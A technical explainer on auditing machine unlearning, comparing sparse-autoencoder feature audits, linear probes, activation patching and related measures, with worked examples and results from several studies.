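The two small models below show what a leftover feature does. Each represents two texts about viruses with three numbers, the third of which is a virus feature. The output layer gives this feature a weight of zero, so at first it has no effect and both models produce the same outputs.

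| | Retrained model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on text 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 2) |
| Activations on text 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 2) |
| Dot product | 0 | 4 |
| Change in output on text 2 after one step on text 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

The last row assumes a step size of 0.1 and a gradient of −1. Training on text 1 teaches the retrained model nothing about text 2. In the unlearned model, the same training gives the virus feature a positive weight, which immediately changes the output on every other text where the feature is active.

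The general result adds these differences up over all the examples:

$$\sum_i \frac{\lVert F^{+}_{\text{retr},i} - F^{+}_{\text{unl},i} \rVert^2}{\eta^2 \lVert g_i \rVert^2} = \left\lVert \Phi_{\text{retr}}\Phi_{\text{retr}}^\top - \Phi_{\text{unl}}\Phi_{\text{unl}}^\top \right\rVert^2$$

$F^{+}_{i}$ contains a model's outputs on the whole set after one step on example $i$, and $\Phi$ contains its activations. The right-hand side compares the same tables of dot products as CKA. If the tables differ, a single step on at least one example makes the two models disagree.

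The proof requires the outputs to agree exactly on the chosen inputs, everything before the output layer to stay fixed, and every gradient to be non-zero, so that training on each example still changes the model. It covers the activations just before the output layer, so it doesn't directly apply to a feature that persists in the middle of a language model and disappears before the end. Most importantly, it shows that the models will diverge, but not that the unlearned one will recover true facts. In the example, the leftover feature moves the output on all virus texts in the same direction. This helps someone recover knowledge only if the texts need similar answers, or if other surviving features distinguish them.

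Dolgova and colleagues removed 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of labeled photographs, from small vision transformers. They froze each model's activations and trained a new output layer on the retain set and half of the forget set. The more a model's features differed from those of the retrained models, the more its accuracy on the forgotten classes differed from theirs, in either direction. Influence unlearning, which estimates how the deleted data had affected the weights, left the features almost as they were in the original model. The features in these experiments were the main directions of variation in the activations, not entries of an SAE dictionary.

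Missing features can also be a sign that unlearning removed too much. When the researchers trained new output layers to classify flowers, models retrained without the forget set reached 90.3% accuracy and the original models 89.7%, but models unlearned with SalUn reached only 80.4%. SalUn had apparently suppressed features that the retrained models have. Restoring those features recovered most of the lost accuracy, while adding random ones did not.

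For language models, the evidence is correlational. Goel and colleagues found that models whose activations retained more information about the forget set were also more vulnerable to attacks that recover forgotten material. A feature that persists after unlearning is therefore a reasonable warning sign for a model that others can fine-tune, even if it doesn't affect the model's current answers.

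### Four combinations

A feature can be active or silent whether or not the knowledge remains, and each combination has at least one plausible cause.

| | Knowledge present | Knowledge absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature active** | The middle layers still encode the facts, but later layers keep the answer out of the output. | The model recognises the topic from words in the text, as a model trained without the forget set would. |
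| **Feature silent** | Other features carry the facts, training pushed the feature just below its threshold, or its label was wrong from the start. | Unlearning deleted the facts together with the component that the feature responds to. |

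## How do feature audits compare with linear probes?

An SAE feature is a kind of linear probe, since both compute a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries. The main difference is that SAE training finds a feature's weights without labels. A feature audit also keeps these weights fixed after unlearning, so the closest equivalent is a probe that the auditor trains on the original model and then freezes.

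An auditor can also refit the probe by training a new one on the unlearned model's activations. A refitted probe can succeed more easily because it can use any direction that happens to separate the labels. In the toy example from the first section, unlearning rotated the virus component and left the vector $(4.4,\ -3.3,\ 0.8,\ 1.9)$. A frozen probe with the old weights $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0,\ 0)$ gives this vector a score of 0. A refitted probe could learn the weights $(0.8,\ -0.6,\ 0,\ 0)$, which give it a score of 5.5.

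A refitted probe may learn the task from the text rather than from anything the model knows. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, one SAE feature separated the two fairly well even though it fired mostly on punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A probe on the raw activations had learned the same shortcut. Freezing a probe doesn't remove a shortcut it learned from the original model, but training the same probe on a reference model shows how well it can do from the text alone.

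| | Frozen before unlearning | Refitted on the unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw activations** | Tests whether the old direction still separates the topic from other text. Misses information that has moved to another direction. | Tests whether any direction does. Can succeed on the wording alone. |
| **SAE features** | The usual feature audit. Misses information that has moved, and anything the dictionary fails to capture. | Trains a classifier on the old dictionary's feature values. Can find information that has moved to other features, but not what is in the residual. |

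### Probes usually detect a concept better

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 two-way classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They took Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they trained a logistic regression on the features, usually 16 or 128, whose mean values differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

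The researchers expected features to help most when the training data was poor, so they tested four difficult conditions. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, flipped up to half of the labels, or tested the probes on texts unlike the training texts, such as translations. In the first two conditions, adding SAE probes to the available methods gave no meaningful gain to someone who always picks the method with the best validation score. In the other two, SAE probes did worse on average than logistic regression. With plenty of clean data, the same person would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and gotten slightly worse results overall. SAE probes beat the other methods on only 2.2% of the datasets.

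In 2024, by contrast, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic had reported that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary ones at recognising text about bioweapons, which is close to what an unlearning auditor cares about. Kantamneni and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. The earlier study used a single dataset, which could be one of the few where SAE probes win. Its baseline may also have been too weak. Bricken and colleagues took each feature's highest value over all the tokens of a text, and for the ordinary probe they did the same with each entry of the activation vector. Taking the maximum makes sense for features, which are each supposed to mean something on their own, but less sense for vector entries, which seldom do.

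Kantamneni and colleagues gave SAE probes each feature's maximum over all tokens on 60 of their datasets. The SAE probes' share of wins rose to 19.6% against ordinary probes that read only the last token, but fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could learn how much weight to give each token. An auditor should probably read features over the whole text, but for a fair comparison, the linear probe should read the whole text too.

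A feature can miss a concept when it appears in another language, which would be a serious failure in an audit. A feature for living rooms identified English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On French translations the AUC was only 0.64, because the feature didn't fire on the French phrase at all. An auditor who measured it on French text would find it inactive even if the model had unlearned nothing.

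Probes can also fail on new kinds of text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in a Gemma 2 chat model that show whether a passage answers the question below it. The best single features were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. Both became erratic on other kinds of unanswerable question, such as equations with an undefined variable or questions about the age of someone the model may not have heard of. The researchers found features that worked well on the new datasets by searching those datasets directly, but the search on the original data had not picked them. Combining more features improved accuracy only on the original data. An auditor who selects features on virology papers may likewise pick the wrong ones for exam questions, so it is worth selecting and testing features on several formats.

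Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so a poor score could mean that the concept has no direction of its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, removed this uncertainty by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. Some features tended to fire together, and some fired only when a more general feature did. They trained SAEs with 4,096 features on this data and scored each SAE feature against the true feature it matched best. The best SAE design reached a mean F1 score of about 0.88, while logistic probes for the 4,096 most frequent true features averaged 0.974.

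The probes had the advantage of correct labels, which SAEs don't get. But the SAEs fell short even in the setting that suits them best, since every concept was a linear direction by construction. The gap could well be larger for a narrow topic, because an SAE with 4,096 features can represent at most a quarter of the true features and is most likely to miss the rare ones. As with the first-letter features, allowing more features to be active at once reduced missed occurrences but increased false ones.

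Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, give a more direct idea of what is lost by relying on a few features. They trained probes on four tasks (two on review sentiment, one on news topics and one on emotions) and averaged the accuracy.

| Probe input | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation vector | 80.0% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| 100 best features | 79.0% | 83.3% | 83.9% |
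| 20 best features | 75.1% | 79.4% | 79.8% |
| Single best feature | 59.1% | 58.2% | 62.7% |
| 20 random features | 47.8% | 45.5% | 47.1% |

Using 100 features comes within about three points of using the full vector, and using 20 comes within about seven. A single feature does much worse, partly because one number can't easily separate four or more classes. An audit that reports one striking feature is therefore much weaker than one that uses many. The SAEs in this test were small and were trained on only five million tokens of Wikipedia text, so larger public SAEs may do better.

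These losses matter when the features don't fire on forget-set text, because a better detector might have found something. If a feature fires strongly on forget-set text and not on other text, it doesn't matter that a probe would have separated them more cleanly.

### What the dictionary leaves out

A probe on raw activations reads the whole vector, which is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{h}$ and the residual $e$:

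$$w \cdot h = w \cdot \hat{h} + w \cdot e$$

A feature audit uses only the features that make up $\hat{h}$, so if the traces of forgotten data were mostly in $e$, every feature could match the reference model while a probe still found the traces.

*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) tests where a model's activations carry one such trace, the sign that a given document was in its fine-tuning data. The researchers split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the residual, then trained a separate detector on each. In controlled experiments with Pythia, a family of open language models, passing the activations through the SAE made detection worse, but detectors recovered much of the lost signal from the residual. Detection was better on the residual than on the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE tested, which covered six architecture families.

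The researchers also tested trivial explanations for the pattern. Vector length, document length and the words in the documents did not account for it, and neither did chance, which they measured by shuffling the labels. They warn that privacy and safety methods that act only on SAE features may leave evidence of the training data in the residual.

A feature audit can also miss leftover knowledge. Suppose a company has to delete someone's letters from a model, and its auditor finds that all the relevant features have returned to their reference levels. A detector trained on the residual might still show that the model had trained on the letters. The residual is a likely place for such a trace, because one document affects the activations so little that capturing its effect would barely reduce the SAE's training loss.

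Reporting the reconstruction error wouldn't reveal the trace either. If the residual has a squared length of 20 and the trace adds a component of length 0.5 at right angles to it, the squared length rises only to 20.25, or by about 1%. The auditor would have to train a detector on the residual, and on a reference model's residual for comparison. This takes little extra work, since the residual is just one vector subtracted from another.

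The study covers fine-tuned models, not unlearned ones, and detecting that a document was in the training data is different from recovering its contents. A model could lose every fact in a letter and still keep some trace of having been trained on it. It is harder to imagine a model keeping the facts without any such trace, so for personal data the finding is a good reason to examine the residual.

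A larger dictionary might capture some of these traces as features, but perhaps not all of them. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2025) examines the part of the residual that is not a linear function of the activation. This part contains fewer features that the SAE has not yet learned than the rest of the residual does, and SAEs trained on it perform worse. A better method of choosing the active features reduced this part only very slightly.

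The residual can matter even when the reconstruction error is low. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations, but nearly all of that variance lay along one dominant direction, the first principal component. The SAEs left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Probes that used only the dominant direction averaged 38.7% on the four classification tasks, little better than guessing, while probes that used everything else averaged 86.3%. An auditor should therefore also calculate the reconstruction error with the dominant direction removed.

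### What features offer in return

Features are trained without labels, so they are less likely than probes to reproduce labeling mistakes. Kantamneni and colleagues observed this in a well-known collection of sentences that people had labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. Scored against that vote, a single feature that fires on ungrammatical text was about as accurate overall as a trained probe. It was considerably more accurate on the sentences with disputed labels, apparently because the probe had learned the labeling mistakes.

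Forget sets contain many labelling errors of this kind. A virology paper has passages about funding, statistics and ethics approval, and a probe trained with all of them labelled "virology" will partly learn to recognise the style of a research paper. These errors can't affect a feature's weights, but they can affect which features the auditor chooses, because that choice relies on the same division into forget and retain text.

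An auditor who chooses the features before unlearning can't adjust the test to the result, which is an advantage over refitting a probe afterward. A probe trained on the original model and then frozen has the same advantage, and it also reads the residual, the part of the activation that the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct.

Features also come with readable descriptions, though these can be wrong. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, a feature picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label described the names of researchers and scientific authors. Researchers can also describe a probe by looking at the text on which it scores highest. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their probes over 2.8 million tokens of varied text and found that the one for detecting ChatGPT's writing reacted to punctuation. Features have the advantage of breaking a topic into parts. A probe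 gives one score for virology, while a group of features may show that text about vaccines still activates the model's old features and text about viral proteins doesn't.

The main advantage of features is that they can reveal something nobody thought to look for. A dictionary covers thousands of subjects at once, while a probe tests only the property in its labels. This is why Kassem and colleagues could use a dictionary to look for unexpected side effects. Checking so many features also produces many false positives. If an auditor checks 16,000 features and flags any change that would occur by chance 1% of the time, about 160 will be flagged even if nothing in the model has changed. An unexpected trace therefore needs a second test on new text, and a probe trained to detect that trace would work well.

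### Readings that track leftover knowledge

The comparisons above show how well a method detects sentiment, grammar and similar properties in models that have not undergone unlearning. An auditor wants a measurement that is high when a model has kept the knowledge it was meant to forget and low when it has lost it. Three studies have tested internal measurements against this standard, all using the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark.

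**Patching.** The Unlearning Depth Score comes from Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. They run the original model on a question and its answer, but at one layer they replace its activations with another model's, at the positions where it predicts the answer. They then measure how much the log-probability of the right answer falls. If the replacement comes from the reference model, the fall $\Delta_l^{\text{ref}}$ shows how much layer $l$ normally contributes from the forget set. If it comes from the unlearned model, the fall $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$ shows how much of that contribution has gone. The score for one fact is

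$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ref}} \cdot \text{clip}\left(\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}/\Delta_l^{\text{ref}},\ 0,\ 1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ref}}}$$

where clip limits the ratio to between 0 and 1, and the sums include only layers with $\Delta_l^{\text{ref}}$ above 0.05. A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that it is as absent as in the reference model.

This reverses Jang and colleagues' restoration test, which put the original model's features into the unlearned model. Here the auditor adds nothing to the unlearned model and uses the original model's later layers as a decoder that is known to work.

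Lee and colleagues compare their score with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to a middle layer to show which words score highest there. In one example, a model had learned to say "I don't know" when asked about an author of historical fiction.

| Layer | Fall with reference activations | Fall with unlearned activations | Erased, by patching | Erased, by the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
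| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 11% | 100% |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 11% | 100% |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 23% | 100% |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 25% | 25% |

Across all layers, measured erasure was 80% with the logit lens and 21% with patching. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning can rotate or distort the activations so that a fixed matrix no longer reads them correctly, while the original model's later layers can still decode them. A frozen SAE feature or probe also reads the activations in a fixed way, so it should be prone to the same error.

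To test the score more widely, they compared how well 20 measures separated 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 trained without it. They then tested the measures' stability on 150 models produced with eight unlearning methods. One stability test rounded the weights to four bits. The other retrained the models on the forget set for one pass, after which a good measure should change about as much in the unlearned model as in the reference. Each measure's overall score is the harmonic mean of its separation and stability.

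| Measure | Separation (AUC) | Stability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.932 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.879 | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength (outputs only) | 0.891 | 0.859 | 0.875 |
| TOFU's truth ratio (outputs only) | 0.947 | 0.379 | 0.542 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.026 | 0.051 |

CKA, the measure that Yong and colleagues used on image classifiers, scored only 0.051 here, mostly because of its score of 0.013 on the retraining test. Its separation of 0.648 is poor but better than chance. The result still supports the basic criticism that unlearning can change the overall arrangement of activations without removing knowledge.

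The depth score has an advantage in the separation test because it uses a reference model and half of the test is recognising models trained without the forget set. Its modest lead over the logit lens, which uses the same reference model, is fairer evidence that patching helps. The larger comparison used only one language model, with about a billion parameters. When no reference model is available, the auditor can average the falls measured with unlearned activations alone. This ranked the 150 models in almost the same order as the depth score (a rank correlation of 0.994), but the average doesn't measure how close a model is to true ignorance.

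The score can also differ widely between facts. A model that had learned to answer "I don't know" scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on names, book titles and every other type. Its average of 0.08 doesn't show this difference, so an auditor should report results by type of question.

Goel and colleagues used their paired probes on each model's final hidden layer to estimate how much information remained about which texts belong to the forget set. The maximum is 1 bit because there are two labels. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.41 bits remained after gradient ascent, 0.26 after negative preference optimization and 0.08 after RMU. A control model retrained without the forget set scored 0.002, which shows that the probes weren't simply learning the labels from the text.

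The estimates are imprecise. The information that unlearning removed and the information that remains should add up to what the original model had, so the total should be the same for every unlearning method. For Llama, however, the total is 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU. This discrepancy is about as large as many of the differences between methods, so only the ranking deserves much trust. RMU's low figure is also odd, because its fixed target direction should make forget-set text easy for a probe to recognise. TOFU's forgotten and retained authors are so alike that RMU may have scrambled both, which could explain the low figure.

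The better evidence for this audit is its link with attacks. Goel and colleagues tried to recover the forgotten material in two ways, by training the model briefly on harmless examples and by removing a direction from its activations. They report correlations between residual information and the success of the attacks:

| Model family | Harmless training | Removing a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 |
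| Gemma | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Qwen | 0.71 | 0.51 |

A strong test that uses only the model's outputs had lower correlations in every case, between 0.24 and 0.51. If the correlations for residual information are ordinary ones, it accounts for a fifth to a half of the variation in how well the attacks work, which is enough to rank models by risk but not to certify one as safe.

**Forecasting recovery.** In August 2026, Song, Liu and colleagues, in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, asked whether an internal reading can predict what later training will bring back. Their measure, J-Access, improves on the logit lens by first multiplying a middle layer's activation by an estimate of what the later layers usually do to it. The auditor asks about a forgotten author without giving the name, and leaves out any question on which the model says it. The author counts as accessible if part of the name is among the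 ten words that the reading favors most, at any of the chosen layers and positions. If $A$ is the share of questions on which this happens, then

$$\text{J-Access} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{reference}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{reference}}}$$

This has the same form as excess persistence, with accessible names in place of feature activity.

Song and colleagues applied it to 398 publicly available unlearned models. In 85% of them, the forgotten authors were more accessible than in the reference model, and the median score was 0.69. They then retrained a selection of these models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. They gave the reference model the same training so they could subtract what a model learns afresh. Models with higher scores recovered more (a rank correlation of 0.35) and needed fewer training steps to do so (−0.70). The correlation with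 recovery was 0.45 among models from the same unlearning method, but only 0.18 among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting, which are the ones an auditor would most want to check.

J-Access couldn't predict which facts would return. Its AUC on individual questions was between 0.50 and 0.56, and the best alternative, the probability the model assigned to the answer before retraining, reached only 0.58. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route that many facts share, so training on a few authors reopens it for the rest. If they are right, an auditor could use internal readings to tell that a model is likely to recover unlearned data, but not whose data it would recover.

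They also trained models to score low on J-Access. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that returned after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. The training had made the names harder for the audit to detect. CRISP trains on SAE features in much the same way, so this result is another reason to audit it with different features. The depth score stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 throughout, showing neither a false improvement nor the higher risk of answers returning. Another model in the same comparison had a only slightly better depth score of 0.81, yet just 2% of its answers returned.

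The three audits don't agree on which method erases most. The table gives the four methods that all of them tested.

| Method | Residual information, Llama (lower is better) | Unlearning Depth Score (higher is better) | Median J-Access (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.32 bits | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.26 bits | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| SimNPO | 0.14 bits | 0.74 | 0.62 |
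| RMU | 0.08 bits | 0.67 | 0.88 |

RMU comes out best on one measure and worst on another, partly because the models differ. The depth scores are for one selected version of each method, while the J-Access figures are medians over many versions. Settings can matter more than the method. For example, Song and colleagues examined one RMU model with a depth score of 0.99 and another with 0.17. When they compared the two measures on the same models, they found mostly agreement, with a rank correlation of −0.72.

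None of the three studies tested SAE features, so no one yet knows whether feature persistence would track leftover knowledge as well as patching does, or only as well as CKA. The experiment would take fairly few resources, because many of the unlearned models are public and one dictionary for the original model would be enough to start with. Researchers could calculate excess persistence for each model, add it to Lee and colleagues' comparison as a twenty-first measure, and check whether it predicts recovery better than a frozen probe does.
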